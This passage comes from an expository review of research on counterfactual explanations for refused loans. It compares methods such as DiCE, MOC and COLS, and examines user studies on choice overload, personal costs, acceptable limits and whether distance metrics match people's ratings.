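Mothilal and colleagues expect diversity to raise the chance that the user can act on at least one suggestion. They include proximity because diversity alone could produce large changes to many features. DiCE handles sparsity separately, by adjusting the counterfactuals after the search.

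### Pareto sets

DiCE still needs values for $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* (Dandl, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) introduces MOC, a method that avoids such weights. MOC scores each candidate on proximity, sparsity, plausibility and a graded version of validity, and returns a whole Pareto front.

Like UGCE, MOC uses a genetic algorithm. It occasionally resets features to the applicant's own values to keep the number of changes down. It favours undominated candidates and, when candidates rank equally, those that differ most from the rest in both their scores and their feature values. It returns every undominated candidate it has found.

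In one example from the paper, a 22-year-old woman wants to borrow 5,951 over 48 months to buy a radio or television. The model gives her a 41% probability of being a good credit risk, and the target is at least 50%. MOC found 136 counterfactuals, but only 82 reached the target. It kept the other 54 because a candidate that misses the target can still do better on another measure, such as distance. A lender would have to filter them out.

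All 82 valid counterfactuals shorten the loan, and 86% of them also change the amount. If the woman needs the full 48 months, none of them will suit her. Perhaps this model would accept only shorter loans, but she can learn little from the length of the list about how much choice she has.

Dandl and colleagues compared MOC with DiCE on ten datasets, allowing each method at most ten counterfactuals per person. For every valid counterfactual from DiCE, MOC found one that dominated it on the four measures. This is a strong result, although MOC directly optimises all four measures and DiCE doesn't. Dandl and colleagues offered charts that summarise such a set of counterfactuals, but left open how users should find the option they want in it.

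In the benchmark by Stępka and colleagues, removing poor candidates cut the pool by 88% on average but still left about eight to twelve options per person on most of the datasets.

Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. *P²CE* (2026) compares its method for finding realistic Pareto sets with MAPOCAM, an older method that guarantees undominated results. On a Taiwanese dataset with a neural network, MAPOCAM took 100 seconds and P²CE took less than one. MAPOCAM's sets scored better on distance and number of changes, but more of their counterfactuals were unrealistic.

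### Expected Minimum Cost

Neither DiCE nor MOC considers what different people would find difficult. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, build the list around that. They draw $M$ plausible cost functions $C_1,\dots,C_M$, each of which could belong to the applicant, and look for the set $S$ with the lowest Expected Minimum Cost:

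$$\mathrm{EMC}(S)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\min_{x'\in S}C_i(x,x')$$

For each cost function, only the option in the set with the lowest value counts, as in the example with two applicants. PEAR uses the same quantity to choose its questions, but here the set is the final answer.

Yadav and colleagues sample a cost function by picking a random set of features that the person is willing to change and dividing the person's willingness among them at random. The cost of a change grows with its size, measured in steps (from high school to a master's degree is two steps), in percentiles of the population, or in a random mix of the two. Changes cost less for features the person is more willing to change.

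Their search algorithm, COLS (Cost-Optimized Local Search), keeps the best set found so far. In each round, it makes a new candidate from each option by changing two features, then checks whether replacing an existing option with any candidate would lower the EMC. Suppose the set is P and R, and Q is a candidate. Replacing P with Q leaves the EMC at 2.5, but replacing R with Q lowers it to 1, so COLS replaces R, the compromise.

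These checks are quick because COLS stores the cost of each option under each sampled cost function. If COLS used DiCE's measure of diversity instead, each swap would change the distances to all the other options.

Yadav and colleagues prove that the EMC never rises from one round to the next. The search can still miss the best possible set, because it can get stuck at one that no single swap would improve. A variant, P-COLS, therefore runs several searches from different starting sets and keeps the best result.

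They compared these algorithms with earlier methods on simulated users. Each method offered ten options per user and made the same number of queries to the model. A user counts as satisfied if their lowest-cost option has a cost below 1, where 1 is the cost of the hardest change to a single feature.

| Method | Satisfied users, Adult | Satisfied users, Compas |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 2.5% | 0.4% |
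| FACE (better of two versions) | 25.3% | 12.2% |
| ActionableRecourse | 49.9% | 65.8% |
| COLS | 72.6% | 82.2% |
| P-COLS | 75.8% | 83.7% |

The reported gains of 22.64 and 25.89 percentage points over the next-best method are both from Adult, one for COLS and one for P-COLS, though the paper's text attributes the second to Compas. The gains on Compas are 16 and 18 points. The abstract of the 2024 version by Yadav et al. gives the larger gain as "25.9% more users", which confuses percentage points with percent. P-COLS satisfied 52% more users on Adult than ActionableRecourse did.

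The test favours COLS, because the researchers drew how hard each simulated user found each change from the same distribution that COLS used to build its lists. Satisfaction stayed about the same even when COLS assumed that people think in percentiles and the users thought in steps. It fell by only about three points when the users were willing to change unusual combinations of features. But all these users still came from the same family of formulas, which can be far from real life. For both sample users shown in the paper, for example, the easiest suggestion according to the formulas is to have a capital loss.

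Three computer science students also compared COLS with ActionableRecourse for 100 simulated users, and by majority vote preferred COLS in 57% of cases and ActionableRecourse in 25%. But the researchers told the students each user's preferences, so the result shows that COLS serves the kind of preferences it assumes, but is no evidence that real applicants have such preferences.

### Diversity is different from coverage

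A set of explanations has good coverage if many people can find an option in it that suits them. Diverse sets don't always have good coverage. Yadav and colleagues showed this by running one simple search algorithm with different goals. Maximising diversity produced the most varied sets but satisfied none of the users, while minimising EMC satisfied 49.8%. COLS produced the least varied sets in this comparison and satisfied 68.8%.

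This shows that diversity alone is a bad goal, as Mothilal and colleagues already suspected. It is weaker evidence against DiCE, which balances diversity against proximity. DiCE probably also did poorly in the main comparison because its options changed about half of the features on Adult, and few simulated users were willing to change that many. DiCE made far fewer changes in the benchmark by Stępka and colleagues, so different settings might have improved its result.

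The salaried applicant and the van buyer show how DiCE's formula can go wrong even with few changes. Suppose the model would accept the $8,000 raise, the $6,000 smaller loan or a new occupation, and the lender wants to show two of these. The plain formula puts them at distances of 0.10, 0.20 and 1 from the application. The raise is 0.30 from the smaller loan and 1.10 from the new occupation. With $\lambda_1$ at 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ at 1, the values Mothilal and colleagues chose, the pair of the raise and the smaller loan scores −0.33, and the pair of the raise and the new occupation scores −0.50. Lower is better, so DiCE would show the raise and the new occupation.

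That pair suits the van buyer, who takes the raise at a cost of 0.10. The salaried applicant's best option is the raise at 0.50, assuming a new occupation is at least as hard. With the less varied pair, the salaried applicant could have taken the smaller loan at 0.20.

Part of the problem is that researchers mean different things by diversity. Laugel and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- diversity in criteria, where the options make different trade-offs between measures, as on a Pareto front;
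- diversity in feature values, where the options lie far apart in the data, as in DiCE;
- diversity in actions, where the options ask the person to change different things.

They argue that diversity in criteria meets unknown needs most directly, but only if users can see the difference. An applicant can see that one option has fewer changes than another, but not that it lies in a denser part of the data. Diversity in actions is easy to see. They argue that diversity in feature values meets no need users have expressed, except perhaps when developers are looking for faults in a model. Yet 24 of the 33 methods in their table aim for it. Some of these just rerun a random search, which doesn't guarantee that the results differ.

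Laugel and colleagues list EMC under diversity in criteria because it caters to different cost functions, but it can still produce redundant options. In the paper by Yadav and colleagues, one sample user gets three options: have a capital loss, become a manager, or do both, even though either change alone is enough.

### How long can the list be?

The main objection to menus is choice overload, the idea that too many options make people choose badly or not at all. Its proponents usually cite *When Choice is Demotivating* (Iyengar and Lepper, 2000). In the paper's best-known experiment, shoppers at an expensive grocery passed a table with either 24 or 6 jams to taste. More stopped when there were 24 jams, but more bought jam when there were 6, as UCLA Anderson Review recounts. Human Factors International, a consultancy, describes similar results with chocolates, where people enjoyed choosing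 more when the selection was larger but were less satisfied with what they chose.

Later research found the effect unreliable. A meta-analysis by Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between experiments. Another, by Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), found that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, when the decision is difficult, and when people are unsure what they want.

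Refused applicants often fit that description. Counterfactuals that change several features are hard to compare, and few people have thought about whether they would rather earn more or borrow less. But applicants have more at stake than someone buying jam, so they may be willing to read more. The short list in the experiment had six jams, so the experiment is a reason not to show people all 82 of MOC's counterfactuals, but it has little bearing on a choice of three.

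*Counterfactual Diversity* tested how many counterfactuals to show people. In the study, 208 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one, two, four or eight counterfactuals for credit decisions. Those who saw two understood the model best, and people who saw many said they would have preferred fewer. More diverse counterfactuals improved neither understanding nor trust.

*Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (Bove, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) reports a lab study with 112 participants, using a loan scenario. Seeing several counterfactuals led to better understanding and higher satisfaction than seeing only one. Bove and colleagues worried that several might confuse people without specialist knowledge, so they also designed an interface that helps users compare them.

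So overload may begin at around four counterfactuals, at least for understanding. But offering several is meant to help people find a change they can make, and its advantage over offering a single compromise depends on their choosing well. Neither study tested whether applicants pick the option that suits them, given how hard each change would be for them.

In simulations, Yadav and colleagues tried lists of 1 to 30 options and found that lists of three to ten satisfied nearly as many users as the longest lists. Three options already satisfied a large share. A lender could start with two or three and show more on request, which would also suit people who keep asking questions to contest a decision.

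Ranges are another way to give people more options without a longer list. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared single values, such as an income of $1,000, with ranges, such as $1,000 to $1,500. The method that produced the ranges guarantees that the model approves every application inside them. In an online experiment with 252 people and mock loan decisions, those who saw ranges understood the system better and were more confident in their answers. Understanding did not differ significantly between explanations shown as numbers, sentences or graphics.

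A range gives an applicant some leeway over how much to change, but less over what to change. The salaried applicant, who can't get the $8,000 raise, can't use a range of higher incomes either, and still needs the smaller loan as a second option.

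## Whether people disagree about which explanation is best

Asking applicants about their costs, or giving them a menu, is worthwhile only if they would choose differently from each other. Choices vary in every study, and there are three possible reasons. Different people may want different things. The situation may matter, so that everyone wants one thing after a refused loan and another after a medical diagnosis. Or the variation may be noise, with the same person answering the same question differently on another day. Only differences between people call for personal explanations. If the situation makes the difference, one rule for each kind of decision is enough. If the variation is noise, a lender learns little from the answers.

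The overall percentage of choices that favor one explanation doesn't show whether people disagree about which is best. Suppose 20 people each choose between two counterfactuals for the same 20 refused loans, and they choose the closer one 65% of the time. This could happen if 13 people always choose the closer one and seven never do, if all 20 people choose it for the same 13 loans and reject it for the other seven, or if everyone picks at random with a 65% chance of choosing it.

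### Plain distance against personal costs

The most direct evidence comes from *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, by Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues. In their initial pilot, 20 crowdworkers chose between pairs of counterfactuals in 20 loan scenarios. The workers chose the closer option in 63.81% of cases and the sparser one in 69.51%, but the one that ranked better on feature costs the researchers had fixed in advance in only 36.29%.

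The first and last figures are one result, and add up to 100% to within a tenth of a point, because the researchers built the pairs so that plain distance favoured one option and their fixed costs favoured the other. Choudhury and colleagues take the 63.81% as a sign that proximity matches people's preferences poorly. But their pairs exclude the cases where both measures favour the same option, and proximity probably predicts best in those cases. The pilot is clearer evidence against guessing people's costs for them, since the guessed costs did worse than no costs.

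The main study had 41 participants, recruited mostly through student mailing lists and personal contacts. Each had two video interviews of about an hour. In the first, they imagined being the applicant in 25 refused loan applications, and each time chose which of two counterfactuals they would be more willing to act on. One option was closer by plain distance and the other by average costs based on the pilot. The researchers used these choices to estimate each person's feature costs with the Bradley-Terry method that Rawal and Lakkaraju had tried only in simulations.

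In the second interview, participants saw 15 new applications and chose between two options for each, one ranked better by plain distance and the other by the participant's own estimated costs. They chose the option fitted to their own costs 80.2% of the time (about 493 of 615 choices). Of the 41 participants, 22 did so in more than 80% of their cases, while two did so in only 40%. If the method suited everyone equally well, a score as low as 40% would be very unlikely in a group this small, so the method probably fits a few people badly.

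This is good evidence that the choices weren't mostly noise. The costs came from one interview and the choices from another, so participants must have been fairly consistent between the two.

The advantage of estimated costs over plain distance is weaker evidence that people differ, because plain distance could be wrong for everyone in the same way. If all 41 participants found it much easier to borrow less than to earn more, their estimated costs would be similar and would still easily beat plain distance. A lender could then use one set of costs for everybody.

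The first interview's results count against this possibility. The average costs correctly predicted most participants' choices between 40% and 60% of the time, about as well as a coin toss. But those averages came from a separate group of only 20 crowdworkers. Averages fitted to the 41 participants themselves might have predicted their choices much better.

A simple check would be to predict each participant's second interview using the costs from someone else's first. People would hardly differ if the predictions stayed nearly as accurate, but personal costs would be worth having if the predictions became much worse.

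P7 and P20 seem to differ. Both put the loan amount first among the five features, but credit score comes second in one ranking and last in the other. If the rankings are stable, advice to improve their credit score would suit one of them far better than the other.

The 80.2% also overstates how much a lender would gain in practice, because it comes only from pairs on which the two measures disagree. If the measures agreed on 70% of ordinary pairs, and people followed them in 90% of those, plain distance would predict 69% of all choices and personal costs 87%. The gap would be 18 percentage points, compared with 60 in the study.

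Another limit of the study is its invented data. Choudhury and colleagues generated 100,000 loan applications with five features, drawing each feature independently. This kept the choices simple, but high incomes were no more common among educated applicants than among others. We therefore can't learn anything from the study about people who care mainly about realism.

### Limits on acceptable change

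For nine further scenarios in the second interview, the interviewer looked for the point at which a change becomes unacceptable. For example, if a participant preferred raising their income from $5,000 to $5,500 over borrowing less, the interviewer increased the target income to $6,000, then $6,500, and so on, until the participant switched to the smaller loan or rejected both options. After a switch, the interviewer made the second option more demanding in the same way.

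Participants gave practical reasons for their limits. P11 would not accept a target credit score above 780, because getting there would take years of on-time payments. P26 could not raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs.

The procedure was almost certain to find limits, since hardly anyone would accept advice to earn ten times as much. It is more useful to know how much the limits vary between people. P11's reason is about how credit scores work, so many other people might name a similar limit, while P26's depends more on their own job. Choudhury and colleagues point out that a lender wouldn't need to infer limits from applicants' choices, because applicants can state them, as they do in UFCE.

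The last ten scenarios tested whether people prefer round numbers, such as an income of $5,500 instead of $5,257.29. Participants chose the rounded option in 50.64% of cases and the precise one in 49.26%, and the researchers conclude that rounding has little effect. The average alone wouldn't prove this, because the researchers rounded up in some scenarios and down in others. People who always chose the smaller change could also average near 50%, even though their choices would be perfectly predictable.

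The reasons participants gave are more convincing. These included how easy a change would be and what they would gain from it in the long run. P43 said that people "prefer better numbers rather than nicer looking numbers". Some saw a higher credit score as a benefit in itself. No measure of distance allows for this, because any change adds to the distance and so counts against the explanation.

### The Acceptability and Weighted Proximity model

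Choudhury and colleagues combine limits and costs in a model of how people choose, called Acceptability and Weighted Proximity (AWP). In the first stage, the person discards every counterfactual that exceeds one of their limits. In the second, they take the nearest of the rest, measured by their own costs. With $\alpha_j$ as the largest acceptable change to feature $j$ and $d_c$ as the distance with personal costs, the chosen counterfactual $x^*$ is

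$$A=\{x' : |x_j-x'_j|\le\alpha_j \text{ for every } j\},\qquad x^{*}=\underset{x'\in A}{\arg\min}\; d_c(x,x')$$

An applicant who gives income and loan amount a weight of 1 each can choose between the $8,000 raise, the loan that is $6,000 smaller, and the compromise that makes half of each change. The distances of these options are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.15, so with no limit on extra income the applicant takes the raise. If they can't earn more than $5,000 extra, they take the compromise. If they can't earn more than $3,000 extra, only the smaller loan is left.

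Costs alone cannot explain a clear preference for the compromise, because its distance is always halfway between those of the other two options, so at least one of them is at least as near. The limits also let the model represent an applicant who could easily work five more hours a week but not ten, which neither PEAR's nor ReAP's cost formula can do.

The paper reports that AWP predicts people's choices with 84.4% accuracy. This figure comes from the nine scenarios about limits, which gave 369 cases across the 41 participants. Both options were acceptable in only 32 of these cases, and participants chose the option nearer by their own costs in 27 of those 32. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%.

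The figure also measures only the second stage of the model, the same weighted distance that predicted 80.2% of choices in the 15 earlier scenarios. It doesn't show that the first stage works, because the researchers inferred the limits from the same answers. They acknowledge that the result may partly reflect overfitting, where the model fits this study better than it would fit new data.

The other 337 cases may matter more. In 91% of the scenarios, the participant found at most one of the two options acceptable, so the costs made no difference to the choice. If real applicants were this strict, a lender could settle most choices just by asking what they can't do. They may be less strict, though, since participants lost nothing by refusing both ways of getting an imaginary loan. In the 15 scenarios behind the 80.2%, participants had to pick one of the two options, so some of them may have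 been choosing between two options they would never take.

### Pooled choices between methods

*Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (Williams, Katakkar and colleagues, 2024) compared three methods of generating counterfactuals in a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk. DiCE's counterfactuals stay near the original but can be unrealistic, while FACE returns real cases from the data. The paper's own method, which lies between the two, treats the original and the counterfactual as a related pair drawn from the same population, and a setting controls how similar they are.

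Each respondent saw counterfactuals from one dataset and made 12 comparisons, each between two methods. They chose the more "satisfying" explanation and gave a reason. The researchers expected respondents to value realism above all, and so to like FACE best and DiCE least.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Main preferences |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 430 | New method over FACE (p = 0.062) and over DiCE (p = 0.149) |
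| LUCAS | 481 | DiCE over FACE (p = 0.014) and over the new method (p = 0.065) |
| Adult | 573 | FACE over DiCE (p = 0.084) |

Only DiCE's win over FACE on LUCAS, an artificial dataset about lung cancer, is statistically significant (p = 0.014). DiCE won about 60% of these comparisons, assuming that comparisons were spread evenly over the three pairs of methods. The result could still be luck, because it is one of nine tests, covering three pairs of methods on each of three datasets. If nobody had any preference, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.014 or lower in nine independent tests would be about 12%.

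The lack of a winner on the other datasets could mean that respondents didn't care which method they got, or that half strongly preferred one method and half another, since the pooled totals would look the same either way.

Individual respondents' answers could show whether people are indifferent between FACE and DiCE or split into two groups with firm, opposite preferences. Each respondent made twelve comparisons, about four for each pair of methods. If everyone were indifferent, only about one respondent in eight would choose the same method all four times, whereas all of them would if they were split into two such groups.

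Respondents' reasons suggest that they cared about particular features. On LUCAS, where the features include anxiety, peer pressure and the yellow fingers that smokers get, one respondent wrote, "i take yellow fingers over anxiety any day." Williams and colleagues suspect that DiCE did well there because it changes few features, so it is less likely to change one that people want left alone. On Adult, respondents objected to suggestions to work 99 hours a week and to get a doctorate for a job in tech support.

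When respondents mentioned the amount of change or detail, they usually wanted more. On German Credit, they gave more detail as the main reason for 28 choices and fewer changes as the main reason for two. On Adult, at least 40 choices were for more detail or information and eight were for fewer changes. This goes against the usual assumption that sparse explanations are better, but these reasons account for only about 8% of the choices on the two datasets. Williams and colleagues think that respondents saw a long list of changes as a detailed plan with more ways to make progress. That would be a misunderstanding if the model's decision changes only when all the listed changes are made.

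In the pilot by Choudhury and colleagues, by contrast, people chose the sparser option about 70% of the time. The two groups may have had different preferences, but they were also doing different tasks. An explanation of someone else's result can be satisfying even with a lot of detail, whereas every extra change in a plan to get a loan is something the applicant has to do. If the task accounts for the difference, the same people could prefer long explanations in one study and short ones in the other.

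### The effect of the situation

The Antwerp study by Ramon and colleagues, which compared different kinds of explanation, provides clearer evidence that the situation matters. In its first part, 216 people answered questions about both targeted advertisements and refused loans. They preferred specific features for the loans but general ones for the advertisements, such as "sports websites" instead of the name of a basketball site. By the study's estimates, the average respondent would choose the specific version 66% of the time for a refused loan but only 41% of the time for an advertisement. Because the same people answered both sets of questions, differences between people can't explain the reversal.

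In the second part, the researchers randomly assigned 960 people to read about either granted or refused loans. When the loan was granted, the average respondent would choose a counterfactual over a ranking of the features for and against the decision 14% to 17% of the time, depending on the size of the loan. When it was refused, the figure was 43% to 51%. This makes sense, because someone who has just got a loan has little use for knowing what would have led to a refusal.

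In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern across more kinds of decision. They randomly assigned 698 people to one of six scenarios, including a refused loan, a medical diagnosis, a delayed journey and a film recommendation. Participants ranked six types of explanation. Overall, they liked a complete list of causes best, and they ranked counterfactuals second to last for how sufficient and understandable they were.

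For the refused loan, however, the two most popular types were counterfactuals and comparisons with someone who had got the loan. For the delayed journey, a comparison with the traveller's usual trip did about as well as the complete list, as did a comparison with a healthier patient for bad medical news.

These two studies show that the situation affects whether people want a counterfactual at all, but not that it affects which of several counterfactuals they want. The study by Spreitzer and colleagues comes closer to showing this, since CARE's counterfactuals got better ratings than Wachter's on school data but mostly not on income data. However, different people rated the counterfactuals for each dataset, and Wachter's method gave more absurd advice on one of them.

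### Cognitive style and other traits

If people's preferences depended on some general trait, a lender could measure that trait once and skip the other questions. Ramon and colleagues tried this with the cognitive reflection test, a set of three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents first, but the answer is 5 cents. People who get the puzzles right tend to think before they answer.

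For loans, people with higher scores had a stronger preference for specific features. The effect was largest for refusals of large loans, where the average respondent would choose the specific version 79% of the time, compared with 89% for someone one standard deviation above the average score and 64% for someone one standard deviation below it. Cognitive style changed the strength of the preference but not its direction. Differences between people justify personalized explanations only if they change which explanation ranks first, so a lender who knew every applicant's score would still give nearly all of them the specific version.

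The scores had no clear effect on the preference for six features over three, or on the choice between specific and general features in advertisements. The true effect on loans may be larger than measured, because respondents said what a fictional consumer would prefer, which reflects their own taste only indirectly. Critics also say the test largely measures skill with numbers.

Other traits have been even less useful. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 288 people decided whether to approve eight loan requests with different kinds of AI help. The researchers divided them by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard, but this didn't account for differences in their accuracy, mental effort or which parts of the screen they relied on. However, the study didn't measure which explanation people liked.

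Spreitzer and colleagues compared 70 participants who knew about machine learning with 65 who didn't. The two groups' answers differed significantly on only one of 15 questions, about how realistic the suggestion from Wachter's method was.

Applicants may still want different things. The salaried applicant and the van buyer could get identical scores on all these tests but need different advice, because how hard each change is for them depends on their circumstances.

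### A test that could separate the three

To measure noise, researchers have to ask the same people the same question more than once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* with a different kind of choice: which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies followed 52 people over up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, in a changing order to make them harder to recognise.

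People gave their usual answer more than 98% of the time on the three pairs where almost everyone agreed, compared with 86% to 88% on the three that divided people. Only five of the 52 were consistent on all six. Inconsistent answers took longer on average and were more common when the two patients were nearly equal according to the person's priorities. This supports the earlier concern about ReAP, whose questions compare options that seem nearly equal.

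With repeated answers, it is possible to calculate how much of a disagreement is real. Let $m_{\text{same}}$ be the chance that two answers from one person match, and $m_{\text{diff}}$ the chance that answers from two different people match. The share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people is

$$\frac{m_{\text{same}}-m_{\text{diff}}}{1-m_{\text{diff}}}$$

This share is 0 if the answers are pure noise and 1 if nobody ever changes their mind. On the pair that divided people most evenly, 53% of answers favoured one patient and 47% the other, so answers from two people would match about half the time. The published averages imply that two answers from one person would match about 80% of the time. The share is therefore (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60. By the same calculation, it is a little over half for the other two divisive pairs. Much of the disagreement was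 real, but a study that asked each question only once would have overstated it considerably.

If choices between counterfactuals are about as noisy as the divisive kidney choices, even a perfect model of someone's preferences would predict only about 86% of their answers, and the 80.2% that Choudhury and colleagues achieved would be close to the maximum. But people may be more consistent when a choice involves their own income rather than strangers' kidneys, or less consistent when the loan is hypothetical.

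In a test for counterfactuals, researchers would show the same people the same pairs at least twice, a week or more apart, for several kinds of decision. They would estimate each person's preferences from the first round and use them to make three predictions. The table shows how accurate each prediction would be if all the variation came from one source.

| Prediction | People differ | Situations differ | Noise |
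|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, same kind of decision | Good | Good | Poor |
| Another person, same kind of decision | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Same person, another kind of decision | Good | Poor | Poor |

Disagreement will have a mix of sources. If a person's preferences predict only their own choices, and only for one kind of decision, a lender would have to ask each applicant about their preferences and couldn't reuse the answers for other kinds of decisions.

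The third prediction is also the hardest to test, because how much a user minds changing a feature can be compared only across decisions that use that feature. Income matters for both a loan and a flat rental, but a school grade depends on other things. The weight a user gives to a measure, such as the number of changes, could be tested across any decisions.

The pairs should be a random sample of the candidates that pass the validity and actionability filters, including pairs on which the measures agree, so that the percentages apply to the choices a lender would face. Participants should also be able to reject both options.

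## Whether the measures capture what people value

Choosing a counterfactual by computed measures only makes sense if those measures reflect something people care about. If they don't, it hardly matters whether a lender weights them equally or asks each applicant for weights. For example, if an applicant mainly wants a suggestion they believe will work, and no measure reflects this, no weighting of distance, number of changes and implausibility will reliably select one.

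Benchmarks still depend on these measures. *RecourseBench* (2026) scores methods by straight-line distance, the number of changed features and the mean distance to the nearest training cases. It treats distance as the overall effort the changes require, and assumes that people find fewer changes easier to understand and carry out. Researchers can check these assumptions by comparing the scores with people's judgements.

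### Seven measures and five questions

The most direct comparison is in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (March 2026), by Liedeker, Ell and colleagues. They recruited 167 people online to rate 85 counterfactuals: 30 about whether a mushroom is edible, 30 about obesity levels and 25 about heart disease. Each person rated 12, so each counterfactual got about 24 sets of ratings.

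Participants saw the original case next to the counterfactual, with the changes highlighted. They then answered five questions about whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. The answers were mostly correlated, so the researchers also averaged them into a combined quality score.

Four of the seven measures have come up before: the number of changes, the distance from the original, the mean distance to the nearest training cases, and the oracle score. The other three were:

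- the trust score, which is high when a candidate lies well inside its new class;
- completeness, which is how much of the combined importance of the model's five most important features belongs to features that the counterfactual changes;
- diversity, which here means how independent the changed features are of each other.

Despite its name, the trust score doesn't involve asking anyone about trust. It is

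$$T(x')=\frac{d_{\text{other}}(x')}{d_{\text{pred}}(x')}$$

where $d_{\text{pred}}$ is the candidate's mean distance to the three nearest cases of its predicted class and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the same for the closest other class. A candidate at a distance of 2 from approved applicants and 3 from refused ones gets a score of 1.5.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score was significantly correlated with combined quality (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in size. If a measure and the ratings are normally distributed with correlation $r$, the measure identifies the better-rated of two random explanations with probability

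$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For the trust score, this is 60%. For the other six measures, it is at most 53%, barely better than tossing a coin.

The overall correlations are close to zero partly because opposite patterns in the separate datasets cancel out. In the mushroom dataset, the number of changes, distance, distance to the nearest cases and diversity correlated negatively with sufficiency of detail, satisfaction and combined quality, with correlations from −0.38 to −0.64. In the obesity dataset, most correlations were positive, and those for diversity, the trust score and completeness reached 0.37 to 0.52. In the heart disease dataset, none was significant.

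At a correlation of −0.64, the measure would identify the better of two explanations 72% of the time, so the relationship isn't weak. But with only 30 mushrooms, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.36 to −0.81. Liedeker and colleagues also calculated 126 correlations within the three datasets, and about six would be significant by chance. The mushroom results are also less independent than they look, because all the features are categories, such as smell or cap colour, which makes distance and the number of changes almost the same measure.

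### Which end of the scale is good?

Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so lower numbers mean better ratings unless the researchers reversed the scale. The paper doesn't say that they did, but two of its conclusions follow only if they did. It concludes from the negative correlations for mushrooms that people prefer fewer and smaller changes, and from the positive correlations for obesity that they prefer fuller explanations.

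The paper's average ratings appear not to have been reversed, so lower numbers probably mean better ratings. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, and the other four questions average between 2.12 and 2.20. If higher numbers were better, participants would have found the explanations rather hard to understand, and less understandable than satisfying.

An earlier study makes this unlikely. In 2024, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people the same five questions about explanations of credit decisions (*An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*). About 75% found the counterfactuals understandable, but only about 40% found them detailed enough.

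The mushroom results suggest that the researchers didn't reverse the ratings before calculating the correlations. If they had, explanations with more changes would have seemed less likely to have enough detail. But in the 2024 study, the share of people who found the detail sufficient rose from about 35% for explanations with one feature to 50% with two and 60% with three.

The obesity results are harder to explain this way. With unreversed ratings, participants would have disliked counterfactuals that changed more of the important features.

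The ratings were probably not reversed, in which case the correlations would run in the opposite direction from what the paper reports. People would have preferred more and larger changes for mushrooms, and counterfactuals with high trust scores would have received worse ratings overall. The correlations would be just as strong, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the coding. But until the researchers clarify the coding, a lender can't use these results to decide whether to show people more changes or fewer.

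### Can a combination of measures predict the ratings?

Liedeker and colleagues also tried all 127 combinations of the seven measures, using five kinds of statistical model. They trained each model on four fifths of the explanations and tested it on the rest. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for those as good as always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

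Random forests did best, with a mean of −0.47, compared with −1.25 for linear regression. One random forest with three measures reached 0.33 for satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, but this was the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations, so it could easily be luck. Using more than three or four measures made the predictions worse.

These results rule out a very strong relationship between the measures and the ratings, but not a moderate one. The heart disease models each learned from only 20 explanations. For normally distributed data, a linear regression with seven measures and 20 training examples does better than guessing the average only if the measures truly account for more than about 39% of the variation in ratings. Similarly, with 25 to 30 explanations, a true correlation of 0.3 between a single measure and the ratings would be statistically significant only about a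 third of the time.

There was also little variation to predict, since the explanations' combined quality scores had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on the four-point scale. If individual raters typically differed from an explanation's true average by 0.6 points, chance in which 24 people rated each explanation would account for about a third of the variance in these scores.

All the counterfactuals came from one generation method, CFProto, which searches for candidates close both to the original case and to typical cases of the new class. Counterfactuals from several methods would probably vary more, and less variation weakens correlations. For example, halving the spread of a measure reduces a correlation of 0.50 to about 0.28.

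The averaging is a bigger problem for choosing an explanation for one person. Like the pooled choices between methods, average ratings can hide opposite preferences, such as when some people prefer few changes and others prefer many. Individual raters agreed little with each other, but the paper can't show whether stable preferences or noise caused this.

### Distance and willingness to act

People rating explanations about mushrooms have no reason to imagine carrying out the changes. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima used a more personal task in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024). They recruited 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan, and based the suggested changes on participants' own jobs, education and working hours.

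Participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income. They submitted 16 facts about themselves and learned that the lender had refused the loan after a two-week review. They then saw five suggestions taken from the profiles of people with higher incomes. One had the fewest changes, one had the smallest total change, and three were random. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether each was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out.

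Neither the number of changes (p = 1.00) nor the distance (p = 0.35) was significantly related to how reasonable people found an explanation. Some participants thought small changes couldn't be the real reason for a refusal. When told to go from junior college to university, one asked, "That's it?" Another gave the highest rating to a suggestion with ten changes, including promotion from employee to president, because "the career is too different".

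Both measures predicted willingness to act (p < 0.001). Willingness was highest for the smallest changes, and one participant said of a small change in working hours that they would "do it in a heartbeat". It fell as the changes grew and then levelled off, so someone who doesn't want to make eight changes for a car loan won't be much less willing to make twelve.

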